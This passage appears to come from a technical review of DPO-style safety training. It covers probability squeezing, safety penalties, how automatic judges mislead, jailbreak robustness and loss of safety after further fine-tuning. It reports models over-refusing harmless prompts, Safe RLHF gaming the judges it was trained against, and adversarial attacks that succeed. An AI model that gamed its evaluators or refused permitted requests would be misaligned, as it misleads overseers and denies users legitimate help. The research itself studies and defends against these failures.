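Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe another way for chosen responses to lose probability, which they call the squeezing effect. They show that lowering the probability of an already unlikely response can shift probability from all other outputs to the most likely one.

It follows from the way a model turns scores into probabilities. Let $p_j$ be the probability of token $j$, and suppose one gradient step of size $\eta$ lowers the log-probability of a rejected token $l$. If the step acts directly on the scores, they change by

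$$\Delta z_l=-\eta\,(1-p_l),\qquad \Delta z_j=+\eta\,p_j\quad\text{for every other token }j.$$

The most likely token therefore gets the largest increase. The probabilities must add up to one, so tokens with small increases lose probability. The table shows one step with $\eta=1$, applied either to an unlikely token or to the most likely one.

| Token | Start | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
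|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

Pushing down D lowers its probability by less than one percentage point but raises A's by ten. Almost all of A's gain comes from B and C. C loses a third of its probability, and would do so even if it belonged to the chosen response. Pushing down A, by contrast, raises the probability of every other token.

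DPO pushes the chosen response's probability up and the rejected response's probability down. At the first token where the two responses differ, both pushes act on the same prediction, and their effects on the scores of all tokens other than those two cancel. After that point, the responses continue from different text, so the upward push no longer directly offsets the downward one.

Ren and Sutherland tested this on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 preference pairs from each of two datasets. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probability of many kinds of response, including paraphrases, answers to other questions and random strings of words. During DPO, almost all of them became less likely. To find where the probability had gone, they summed the log-probabilities of the model's most likely token at each position along the chosen response.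 This total rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs. In supervised training, the log-probability of the chosen response had risen only from −130 to −90. A model that puts this much probability on its top token at every step tends to repeat itself.

Their remedy was to run supervised training on both the chosen and rejected responses before DPO, so that DPO would not have to lower the probability of text the model was already unlikely to produce. After four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT chose the resulting model's answers over the baseline's 69% of the time, and Claude did so 60% of the time.

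The remedy did not work as well in *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026), which measured changes in log-probability on a 410-million-parameter Pythia model. The gap in the table is the change for chosen responses minus the change for rejected ones, before multiplying by beta.

| Method | Gap | Chosen responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO after supervised training on both responses | 8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
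| IPO | 8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Gate-DPO | 8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

Mouiche and Bahi's own method, Gate-DPO, multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a factor between 0 and 1, which depends on the average probability the policy gives each of that response's tokens. The factor is near 1 when the average is well above 10%, one half at 10%, and less than 0.01 close to zero. This one change turned a loss of 11.90 into a gain of 1.17, which suggests that much of the damage comes from continuing to push down responses that are already improbable. They did not test safety, and they compared the models' answers on only 30 prompts.

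Displacement also varies greatly between models. With the same Anthropic data, plain DPO lowered chosen responses by 6.24 on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model but by only 0.06 on LLaMA-7B, a predecessor of the model Kim and Lee used. Displacement in their DPO run may therefore have been smaller than its curve suggests, or the curve may reflect their settings.

Researchers still disagree about the best remedy. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces squeezing to rapid growth in errors along directions where the loss curves sharply, and proposes an optimiser that avoids regions of high curvature. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* replaces the KL divergence in the underlying objective. Removing the downward push entirely would probably be a mistake, because *Understanding Negative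 Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) finds signs that the push helps DPO generalise better than supervised training.

### Whether a third response should help

ADPO pushes down two responses per prompt instead of one. The research on displacement gives reasons to expect either better or worse results from this.

A toxic reply usually differs more from the chosen reply than an ordinary rejected reply does. Razin and colleagues found that pairs with larger differences cause less displacement, so training on the toxic comparison could work better than training on a pair of similar refusals. ADPO also takes its toxic replies from the model itself. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) argues that self-generated rejected responses reduce squeezing because the model tends to assign them high probability.

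ADPO's toxic replies may be very rare without the control token, even if they are common with it. Kim and Lee also sampled these replies at a temperature of 1.5, which raises a token's odds from 1:100 to about 1:22. Both the control token and the high temperature favour improbable text, which makes squeezing worse. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, likewise attributes the problem to "easy negatives", for which the loss is already small but DPO's weighting does not shrink the gradient enough.

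ADPO's fine-tuning on toxic dialogues may reduce the problem, because it resembles Ren and Sutherland's remedy and seems to affect the model even without the token. On conversations designed to provoke harmful replies, Kim and Lee's fine-tuned model gave toxic replies 13.3% of the time, compared with 4.7% for a model fine-tuned without toxic dialogues. The fine-tuning therefore probably made the toxic replies less improbable.

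The other feature is ADPO's small starting weight, which gives little influence to triples whose toxic reply is very unlikely without the token. This works like a crude version of Gate-DPO's factor and would reduce squeezing on the triples most prone to it. But it also weakens the upward push on the chosen reply, whereas Gate-DPO weakens only the downward push. If the small weight explains the smoother curve, the benefit comes from training less on difficult triples, and a clear criterion for toxicity contributes little.

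Before training, a developer can compute the policy's log-probability per token for each toxic reply, without the token. If most of these values are far below those of the rejected replies, the third response is more likely to do harm than good.

### An explicit safety term that did not stabilise DPO

Cherednichenko and Klypa tested more directly whether a safety penalty prevents displacement, although they used SafeDPO instead of ADPO. They tracked the probability of preferred responses while training a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on PKU-SafeRLHF. This probability fell markedly under DPO and SafeDPO, but not under their own method, Suan, which pulls both the preferred and rejected responses towards the reference model.

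The explicit safety term also did not preserve the models' general abilities. The table gives results for Gemma 2 and Falcon 3, which did much better. Helpfulness is an AI judge's score from 1 to 5 on AlpacaEval. MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge test with four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%.

| | Gemma 2: helpfulness | Gemma 2: MMLU | Falcon 3: helpfulness | Falcon 3: MMLU |
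|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 4.37 | 64.3% | 4.34 | 62.3% |
| DPO | 3.58 | 58.1% | 4.16 | 60.0% |
| SafeDPO | 2.13 | 33.2% | 4.01 | 59.6% |
| Suan | 4.33 | 63.8% | 4.51 | 62.0% |

Gemma 2 lost most of the knowledge the test measures when trained with SafeDPO, but only about six points when trained with DPO. Cherednichenko and Klypa also used the safety labels to build the pairs for DPO, so a likely cause of the difference is SafeDPO's margin, which prolongs the downward push and can worsen squeezing.

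The comparison favours Suan somewhat. Cherednichenko and Klypa tuned its settings on a Llama 3.1 model, partly on benchmarks they also used for the main results, but ran DPO and SafeDPO with published defaults. They trained at a peak learning rate of $2\times10^{-4}$, and a lower rate might have kept SafeDPO stable. Even so, the results contradict any general claim that adding a safety penalty makes DPO more stable.

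Prolonged pushing may also explain why DPO's output collapsed at a beta of 0.01 in their sweep on Llama 3.1, because DPO takes longer to stop pushing when beta is smaller. With a beta of 0.1, a pair's weight falls to 0.1 when the log-probability gap has grown by 22, but with 0.01 the gap has to grow by 220. The smaller beta also shrinks the gradient, but an adaptive optimiser compensates for much of this, so training can continue to push down responses that are already extremely unlikely.

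In the same sweep, every increase in Suan's beta kept the model closer to the reference model. This makes sense because Suan's beta only sets the strength of the pull towards the reference model, whereas DPO's beta affects step size, stopping point and sharpness. The same beta value therefore has different effects in the two methods, so the sweep compares how they respond to their own coefficients, not how they perform at equal strength.

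Cherednichenko and Klypa cite earlier work in which DPO performed best at a beta of around 0.1 and worse at about 0.01 and at 1 or more. Kim and Lee's DPO run used 0.9, close to the upper end of that range. They report it as their best setting but show no sweep, so readers cannot tell how thoroughly they searched.

### A test that could settle the question

A fair test has to separate the effect of the toxic response from the effects of everything else that changes when a developer switches from DPO to ADPO, and six versions of the loss are enough to do this. Every training run starts from the model fine-tuned with toxic dialogues and uses the same prompts and replies, a beta of 0.3 and, where it applies, a gamma of 0.2.

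| Version | Responses in the loss | Gradient weight at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | Chosen, rejected | 0.5 |
| Published ADPO | Chosen, rejected, toxic | Varies, often small |
| ADPO with the ordinary reference model in both margins | Chosen, rejected, toxic | 0.5 |
| Two-pair DPO | Chosen against rejected, chosen against toxic | 0.5 for each pair |
| Offset DPO | Chosen, rejected | Same as published ADPO |
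| Placebo | Chosen against rejected, chosen against another ordinary reply | 0.5 for each pair |

Two-pair DPO treats the toxic reply as an ordinary rejected one. Each pair has its own sigmoid, and the toxic pair uses gamma in place of beta. At the first step its gradient is identical to that of ADPO with the ordinary reference model:

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\beta+\gamma)\nabla_\theta\ell_w-\beta\nabla_\theta\ell_l-\gamma\nabla_\theta\ell_t\right].$$

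Any later difference between these two versions must come from putting both comparisons inside one sigmoid.

Offset DPO gives each pair the same starting weight as ADPO without using the toxic reply as a training target. Its loss is $-\log\sigma(m+c)$, where $m$ is the usual reward margin and $c$ is the triple's toxic margin, measured before training and held constant. In the earlier example $c$ is 3.2, so the pair's starting weight is 0.04. The placebo uses the same loss as two-pair DPO but replaces the toxic reply with one that the model generated without the token.

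All replies should be sampled at the same temperature, and a safety classifier should confirm that the toxic replies are toxic and the placebo replies are not. Each version needs at least five seeds. Kim and Lee's fine-tuning and preference training took about 17 hours in total on four A100 GPUs, so 30 runs would take roughly three weeks on the same hardware, or less if all the runs share one fine-tuned model.

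On held-out prompts, the developer should log the following at regular intervals, without the control token:

- the log-probabilities of the chosen, rejected and toxic replies, both in total and per token;
- the log-probability of the model's likeliest token at each position, which reveals squeezing;
- the average log-ratio over replies that the policy has just generated, which estimates the actual KL divergence.

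Shi and colleagues identify two more warning signs that are easy to record: a fall in the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens (how evenly they share their probability) and a fall in their combined probability. The developer should also read some of the generated replies, because the log-probabilities of fixed responses cannot show which new responses the model now produces instead.

It is better to compare the runs when the gap between chosen and rejected replies has grown by the same amount, say 10 in log-probability, than after the same number of updates. After equal updates, a version that learns more slowly will look smoother and show less displacement simply because it has learned less. If ADPO looks better after 1,000 updates but not at an equal gap, it has only trained more slowly.

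| Explanation for ADPO's smoother curve | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Kim and Lee's choice of beta or starting model | Plain DPO is as stable as published ADPO once both match |
| ADPO's small starting weight | Offset DPO is as stable as published ADPO, while ADPO with the ordinary reference model is not |
| A clear criterion for toxicity | Two-pair DPO keeps chosen replies more likely than plain DPO does, and the placebo does not |
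| An extra comparison of any kind | The placebo does as well as two-pair DPO |
| Combining both comparisons in one sigmoid | ADPO with the ordinary reference model is more stable than two-pair DPO |

More than one explanation could be right. The results could also show that the toxic reply does harm. If so, the probability of chosen replies would fall further in two-pair DPO than in plain DPO, while the model's most likely tokens would gain probability. The effect would be largest on prompts whose toxic replies were least likely at the start.

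Testing Kim and Lee's claim about hyperparameters also requires a sweep. The developer could repeat plain DPO, published ADPO and two-pair DPO with beta at 0.1 and 0.9, changing gamma in proportion, and with the learning rate at a third and three times its original value. The developer should define a failed run before starting, for example as one where the chosen replies' log-probability falls by more than 5 or repetitive output exceeds a set rate. ADPO is less sensitive to its settings than plain DPO if it fails in fewer of these runs, and the toxic reply explains the difference only if two-pair DPO also fails in fewer runs than plain DPO.

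## Judging whether the trained chat model is safer

A model can stop giving unsafe responses by refusing every request or by losing the ability to write coherent text, so a lower rate of unsafe responses is only part of the evidence that a safety penalty worked. Kim and Lee measured more than toxicity for ADPO, Kim and colleagues measured more than harmlessness for SafeDPO, and the extra measures change the conclusion in both cases.

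### What to measure together

| Measure | Prompts to use | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses | Plainly harmful requests | The model still helps with harm |
| Over-refusal | Harmless requests with alarming wording | The model reacts to words instead of meaning |
| Evasiveness | Hostile and ordinary conversations | The model avoids the subject without refusing |
| Helpfulness | Ordinary requests, and harmful ones that allow safe help | The model has become less useful |
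| Resistance to adversarial prompts | Harmful requests in disguise | The model refuses only the obvious version |

Evasiveness needs its own measure because many tests detect refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot". A model that answered everything with "I don't understand the question" would pass such a test of over-refusal and also give no unsafe responses.

The developer should run all five tests on the starting model, plain DPO and the penalised version, using the same prompts for each. The developer can then count the prompts on which two models differ. Kim and colleagues did this for 798 test prompts, with an automatic cost model as the judge. SafeDPO gave unsafe answers to 25 prompts and Safe RLHF to 88. Safe RLHF answered 9 of SafeDPO's 25 safely, and the developer should read new failures like these first.

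A perfect score on a short test is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. A model that responds unsafely 1.5% of the time still has about a one in 20 chance of answering 200 prompts safely. Users can also repeat a request, and if each reply has an independent 1% chance of being unsafe, ten attempts will produce at least one unsafe reply about 10% of the time.

### ADPO: less evasion, but not less toxicity

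In 2024, Kim and Lee tested their models on adversarial conversations from the test set of Bot Adversarial Dialogue and ordinary ones from Blended Skill Talk, in which two people chat while showing knowledge, empathy or an assigned personality. GPT-4 decided whether each reply was coherent, evasive or toxic. The table gives the percentage of replies in each category.

| Model | Toxic dialogues in fine-tuning? | Adversarial: toxic | Adversarial: evasive | Adversarial: coherent | Ordinary: evasive | Ordinary: coherent |
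|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | No | 4.7 | 35.1 | 86.0 | 9.4 | 91.3 |
| DPO | No | 0.1 | 56.0 | 91.5 | 23.7 | 81.5 |
| Fine-tuned only | Yes | 13.3 | 31.7 | 73.8 | 2.2 | 98.5 |
| DPO | Yes | 0.2 | 41.5 | 89.8 | 10.9 | 87.7 |
| ADPO | Yes | 1.2 | 33.9 | 92.6 | 2.7 | 98.0 |

The fair comparison for ADPO is the DPO model that began from the same fine-tuned weights. On adversarial dialogues, 1.2% of ADPO's replies were toxic, compared with 0.2% of DPO's, and 33.9% were evasive, compared with 41.5%. On ordinary dialogues, 2.7% of ADPO's replies were evasive, compared with 10.9% of DPO's. The penalty on toxic replies therefore reduced evasion relative to DPO but did not reduce toxicity. Kim and Lee write that all of ADPO's toxicity figures fell below 1%, but the figure in their table for adversarial dialogues is 1.2%.

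On adversarial dialogues, ADPO's advantage in evasiveness is 7.6 points over the DPO model that shares its starting point and 22.1 points over the other DPO model, which was evasive 56.0% of the time. About two-thirds of the larger advantage therefore came from fine-tuning on toxic dialogues, which anyone can do before ordinary DPO. The proportion is similar on ordinary dialogues.

A published sample shows what the remaining difference can look like. A user who has just lost a job asks for help burning down the boss's house. The DPO model asks the user to hold on and explain the question. The ADPO model gives a clearly better reply, advising against violence and suggesting that the user talk to a friend or relative.

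The difference in toxicity is small in absolute terms. If each model answered each of the 772 test dialogues once, ADPO gave about nine toxic replies and DPO one or two. Kim and Lee compared GPT-4's judgements with human ones on 300 responses and found an F1 score of 0.776. (F1 combines the share of the judge's positive verdicts that are right with the share of true cases that the judge finds; a perfect judge scores 1.) That is reasonable agreement, but it is weak evidence of how well GPT-4 measures toxicity rates this low, because a random sample of 300 responses contains only about three toxic ones if the rate is 1%. The gap in evasiveness is too large to be explained by the choice of test dialogues, but it comes from one training run per method, and the models may have used different values of beta.

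### SafeDPO: few unsafe responses and more refusals

Kim and colleagues compared SafeDPO with six other methods for training the same kind of 7-billion-parameter model. The harmless ratios in the table were measured on the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts, and a reward model scored helpfulness on the same scale as in the margin experiments. GPT-5.1 judged the XSTest responses. All figures except helpfulness are percentages.

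| Method | Harmless, by cost model | Harmless, by GPT-4 | Helpfulness | Harmless on XSTest's unsafe prompts | Over-refusal on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 45.5 | 53.0 | 0 | not reported | not reported |
| DPO on helpfulness | 37.6 | 43.4 | 10.0 | 14.5 | 0 |
| The same, without unsafe winners | 49.8 | 58.7 | 9.1 | 26.5 | 0.4 |
| DPO on harmlessness | 75.7 | 83.8 | 0.5 | 81.5 | 4.0 |
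| Safe RLHF | 89.0 | 96.6 | 4.2 | 84.5 | 3.2 |
| SACPO | 89.6 | 96.1 | 2.8 | 86.0 | 2.4 |
| P-SACPO | 85.5 | 94.1 | 3.9 | 84.5 | 1.2 |
| SafeDPO | 96.9 | 100 | 4.6 | 100 | 12.4 |

SafeDPO is the safest model by every measure in the table. The cost-model figures differ by about a point from those in the margin experiments, which shows roughly how much such scores vary. SafeDPO's weakness is still over-refusal. XSTest includes 250 harmless prompts, one of which asks how to kill someone in a video game. SafeDPO fully or partly refused 31 of them, DPO on harmlessness 10 and P-SACPO 3.

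Filtering unsafe winners out of DPO's training data alone raised the harmless ratio by 12 points when scored by the cost model and 15 when scored by GPT-4. SafeDPO added another 47 and 41 points. Kim and colleagues conclude that filtering is not enough and that safety has to enter the optimisation objective. The results support the first claim well, but the second is less clear, because most of SafeDPO's advantage comes from swapping pairs, which is also a change to the data. Kim and colleagues report that SafeDPO matched Safe RLHF on harmlessness and helpfulness even without its margin.

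Human ratings give a worse figure for safety. Three models each wrote two responses to each of 100 test questions, and five annotators rated them.

| | Rated safe | Rated helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 0.430 | 0.868 |
| Safe RLHF | 0.932 | 0.497 |
| SafeDPO | 0.943 | 0.499 |

People judged 5.7% of SafeDPO's responses unsafe, while GPT-4 found no unsafe responses in the full test set. Using a sample of 100 questions from the same test set should not produce a gap that large. SafeDPO's lead over Safe RLHF is about two responses out of 200.

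The annotators had to ignore morality when rating helpfulness, so a safe model is bound to lose points on a test set full of harmful requests. The fall in helpfulness from 0.868 to 0.499 is therefore less severe than it looks. Kim and colleagues give the example of a frustrated user who wants to abuse a pet without anyone noticing. A list of ways to avoid detection counts as helpful but harmful, while a response that suggests healthier ways to handle frustration counts as harmless but unhelpful.

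The share of responses that are both safe and helpful would be more informative. Kim and colleagues do not report it, but their averages limit what it can be. At most 43% of the supervised model's responses can have been both, because only 43% were safe. For SafeDPO the share must be at least $0.943+0.499-1$, or 44%. So SafeDPO probably gave at least as many responses that were both safe and helpful, despite its much lower helpfulness score. Studies like this should report the joint share.

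Kim and colleagues also trained SafeDPO and Safe RLHF with three random seeds each. The standard error of the average cost was 0.13 for SafeDPO and 0.63 for Safe RLHF, which uses reinforcement learning, so SafeDPO's results were more consistent. They didn't make this comparison with plain DPO, so the result doesn't show that a safety penalty makes DPO more consistent.

### How automatic judges mislead

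An automatic judge can favour a method because that method was trained against a very similar model. Kim and colleagues demonstrated this by scoring their models with two sets of judges. One set had almost the same training data, architecture and settings as the reward and cost models that Safe RLHF trains against. The other set produced the scores in the main table. The two sets use different scales, so only the order of the methods within a column is meaningful.

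| | Helpfulness, similar judge | Harmlessness, similar judge | Helpfulness, other judge | Harmlessness, other judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 10.0 | 11.8 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| SafeDPO | 1.3 | 7.7 | 4.6 | 6.0 |

Safe RLHF appears far ahead on both counts with the similar judges, but SafeDPO leads on both with the others. Safe RLHF had learned to produce text that one particular pair of models scores highly. Even the similar judge classified more of SafeDPO's responses as harmless (96% against 91%). Safe RLHF could still get a better average score because an average can rise when already harmless responses get more extreme scores. The share of unsafe responses is harder to inflate this way.

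The second set of judges is not fully independent either, because it comes from the organisation that published PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset whose safety labels SafeDPO trained on. A judge that classifies responses by the same criteria as those labels will rate SafeDPO as safer than a judge with different criteria would.

Helpfulness scores can also depend on safety. GPT-4 gave the supervised model 4.25 out of 10 for helpfulness and DPO on helpfulness preferences 4.32, even though the DPO model was trained to be helpful. SafeDPO got 8.14. In one published example, a user asks for the best scams to take people's money. The DPO model's detailed list got between 1 and 2 for helpfulness, while SafeDPO's suggestion of legal ways to earn money got between 8 and 10. These scores are defensible, but they measure safety a second time. GPT-4's helpfulness and harmlessness scores will therefore rise together,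 and a reader who plots them may conclude that making a model safer doesn't make it less helpful.

Kim and colleagues addressed this by comparing helpfulness only where both responses were safe. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, SafeDPO beat DPO on helpfulness in 84.5% of all comparisons but in 62.1% of the restricted ones. However, the restriction keeps the prompts on which even a model without safety training behaves well. GPT-4 had found both models safe on only 346 of the 798 prompts. The 62.1% therefore applies to milder questions, and a separate set of ordinary requests would test helpfulness more cleanly.

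Plain errors matter as well. Suppose a judge flags a share $a$ of the responses that are really unsafe and wrongly flags a share $b$ of the safe ones. If the true unsafe share is $p$, the measured share is

$$q=a\,p+b\,(1-p).$$

With $a$ at 0.8 and $b$ at 0.05, a true share of 20% produces a measured share of 20%, and a true share of 2% produces one of 6.5%, so a tenfold improvement looks about threefold. The models would still be ranked correctly if $a$ and $b$ were the same for all of them, but training changes how a model writes, so $a$ and $b$ may differ. ADPO's replies engage with a hostile user more often than DPO's do, which gives a judge more to flag. Some of ADPO's extra toxicity could come from this, and a person could check by reading the nine or so replies.

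Language-model judges can be very unreliable on adversarial prompts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares them with human labels on 6,442 samples from adversarial tests. On average the judges did only slightly better than a coin flip, and they overstated how often attacks succeeded. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes a case in which the choice of judge changed which model looked more vulnerable to an attack. A rule-based judge put the attack's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge put it at 64% and 36%. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that judges are better at recognising explicit harm such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

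People do not agree perfectly either. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025), Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues had three people label each of 1,000 responses. The judge model Llama Guard 3 agreed with the annotators 77.7% of the time, excluding cases they marked as uncertain. The annotators agreed with each other 75.5% of the time. A judge with this level of agreement is usable for large differences, but for differences of a few points, a developer needs human labels on a sample of responses from each model to estimate $a$ and $b$ separately for each.

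### Other models, datasets and attacks

Other models trained with SafeDPO did not match the original model's 100% score on the unsafe half of XSTest. Zhao and colleagues tested the method on the same 200 prompts in their B-DPO paper, using a different judge and training for one epoch instead of three. After SafeDPO, the share of safe responses fell from 82.5% to 80.5% for Qwen2, but rose from 75.0% to 81.5% for Mistral and from 80.5% to 85.5% for Vicuna. The comparison with the original result is loose because these models had already had instruction training and Zhao and colleagues were promoting a rival method. It still suggests that the 100% score depended on the particular model, training recipe and judge.

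SafeDPO did worse than plain DPO against GCG attacks on all three models. More worryingly, it left Mistral less safe against these attacks than it had been before any preference training, lowering its share of safe responses by 30 points from 77.0%. The same Mistral model became much safer on plain harmful requests and on a second kind of attack, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the loss. DOOR resisted several attacks better than DPO, but it was trained to resist one of them.

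Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues studied how well the safety of models trained using DPO without a penalty term generalises to attacks not seen in training. They collected 2,949 harmful requests from nine public datasets, sorted them into 27 topics and combined them with 18 attack styles. The resulting dataset, Egida, has 61,830 entries. They used separate topics and attack styles for training and testing, so a model could not succeed by recognising those it had been trained on.

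They trained two Llama 3.1 models (8 and 70 billion parameters) and two Qwen 2.5 models (7 and 72 billion). For each, they found requests that got an unsafe response and paired that response with a safe one from another model. The attack success rate on the unseen topics and attack styles fell by 10 to 30 percentage points. Most of the gain came from the first 2,000 pairs, except on the smaller Qwen model, which kept improving steadily. Adding more pairs helped more than adding more topics or attack styles. The longest runs cost about $3 for a small model and $20 for a large one.

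This makes plain DPO on clean pairs a strong baseline for any penalty. Every pair in the study set a safe response against an unsafe one, which is what SafeDPO's data rule is meant to produce from mixed pairs. An extra loss term would have to beat DPO on data of this quality to show that it is worth having, and the comparison with DPO on helpfulness labels doesn't test that.

Over-refusal appeared here too, but it varied by model. The larger Llama model's refusals of harmless but alarming-sounding requests rose to more than 20% with close to 4,000 training pairs. The smaller Llama model was stable at first, but with 50,000 examples it refused up to 35% of such requests, and 70% of an especially difficult subset. The larger Qwen model remained stable even with 100,000 examples. The larger Llama model's scores on multiple-choice tests did not change, but its written answers moved much further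 from the reference answers. Multiple-choice tests can therefore fail to detect damage that users would notice.

### After further fine-tuning

Many developers adapt a chat model to their own task after its safety training, often using harmless data. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, show how much of the safety training this can undo. They used two versions of Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), the original and one with extra supervised training on refusals. They fine-tuned each version on harmless instructions and measured how often it complied with the harmful requests in the HEx-PHI benchmark. The last two columns show results for LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

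| Version | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 5,000 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| With 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| With 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |

A score of 0% before the harmless fine-tuning did not predict a low score after it. The version with 256 safety examples looked safer than the original at first but ended up less safe in every column.

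Part of this damage reflects a general loss of ability. When Guo and colleagues trained all the weights on 100 examples, the Llama versions also lost 13 to 16 points on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, which suggests the training recipe was harsh. But a Qwen 2.5 model with 256 safety examples lost only three points on MMLU, and its attack success rate still rose from 0% to 72.4%.

Ten safety examples brought the rate back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Guo and colleagues explain this from the model's internal states: the signal for refusal survives fine-tuning, but a stronger signal for compliance overrides it near the output. When they copied the last layer's internal state from the safe model into the damaged one, almost all of the preference for refusing returned.

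The wording of the safe responses may affect how long the effect of safety training lasts. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, found that a model learns a fixed refusal as quickly as an arbitrary fixed sentence. They argue that such a habit has little connection to the request and is easy to overwrite, so they trained models on responses that explain what is wrong with the particular request. In three supervised experiments, this gave the lowest rate of harmful responses after further fine-tuning, but the rates still rose from 29%, 35% and 11% to 59%, 61% and 70%. The advantage was small compared with this loss of safety. They also report that these specific responses make DPO's safety training last longer.

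Another explanation for the fragility is that safe behaviour depends on a small part of the network. In *Addition by Subtraction* (2026), Dashtbani and Dmitrienko switch off the parts that matter most, a few at a time, while training the model with DPO, so that the rest of the network has to learn to refuse too. The resulting models resisted direct tampering with their weights much better, and also resisted ordinary adversarial prompts not used in training. The study does not cover further fine-tuning, which is different from this kind of tampering.

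Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's comparison of defences also shows why attack resistance and over-refusal should be judged together. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, three defences cut the success rate of adversarial prompts from 48% to between 16% and 22%. One of them refused 48% of harmless XSTest prompts, while the other two refused 4% and 1%. The method that refused 1% was their own, which had trained on 150 of the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest. They tested on the remaining 100, so the test prompts were new to the model but similar to those it had trained on.

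The ADPO and SafeDPO papers report no tests after further fine-tuning. A developer who expects others to adapt a model should briefly fine-tune both the penalised model and the plain DPO model on harmless data, then repeat all five measurements and compare the two.

### Larger models

The studies of safety penalties used small models by current standards. Kim and colleagues tested models of up to 13 billion parameters because they lacked the memory for larger ones. The harmless ratios show no trend with size, but five models from different families are weak evidence of how a much larger one would behave. The SafeDPO, BSO, B-DPO and Suan studies all used PKU-SafeRLHF data for training, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had used different datasets.

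The Egida study offers some evidence from larger models, though only for plain DPO. Before the extra training, its 70- and 72-billion-parameter models were safer than the small ones. During training, model family mattered more than size: after 1,000 pairs, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model was safer than the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Over-refusal rose early in the larger Llama model, which nobody could have predicted from the smaller one. Size may not be the cause, since Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher for the large models. But the larger Qwen model trained at that rate without the problem.

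These studies don't show how an explicit penalty affects today's frontier models. Guo and colleagues also call it an open question whether the fragility they found persists at that scale. Over-refusal differed so much within a single model family that a developer should repeat the over-refusal test at full size and with the final learning rate instead of relying on a small trial run.
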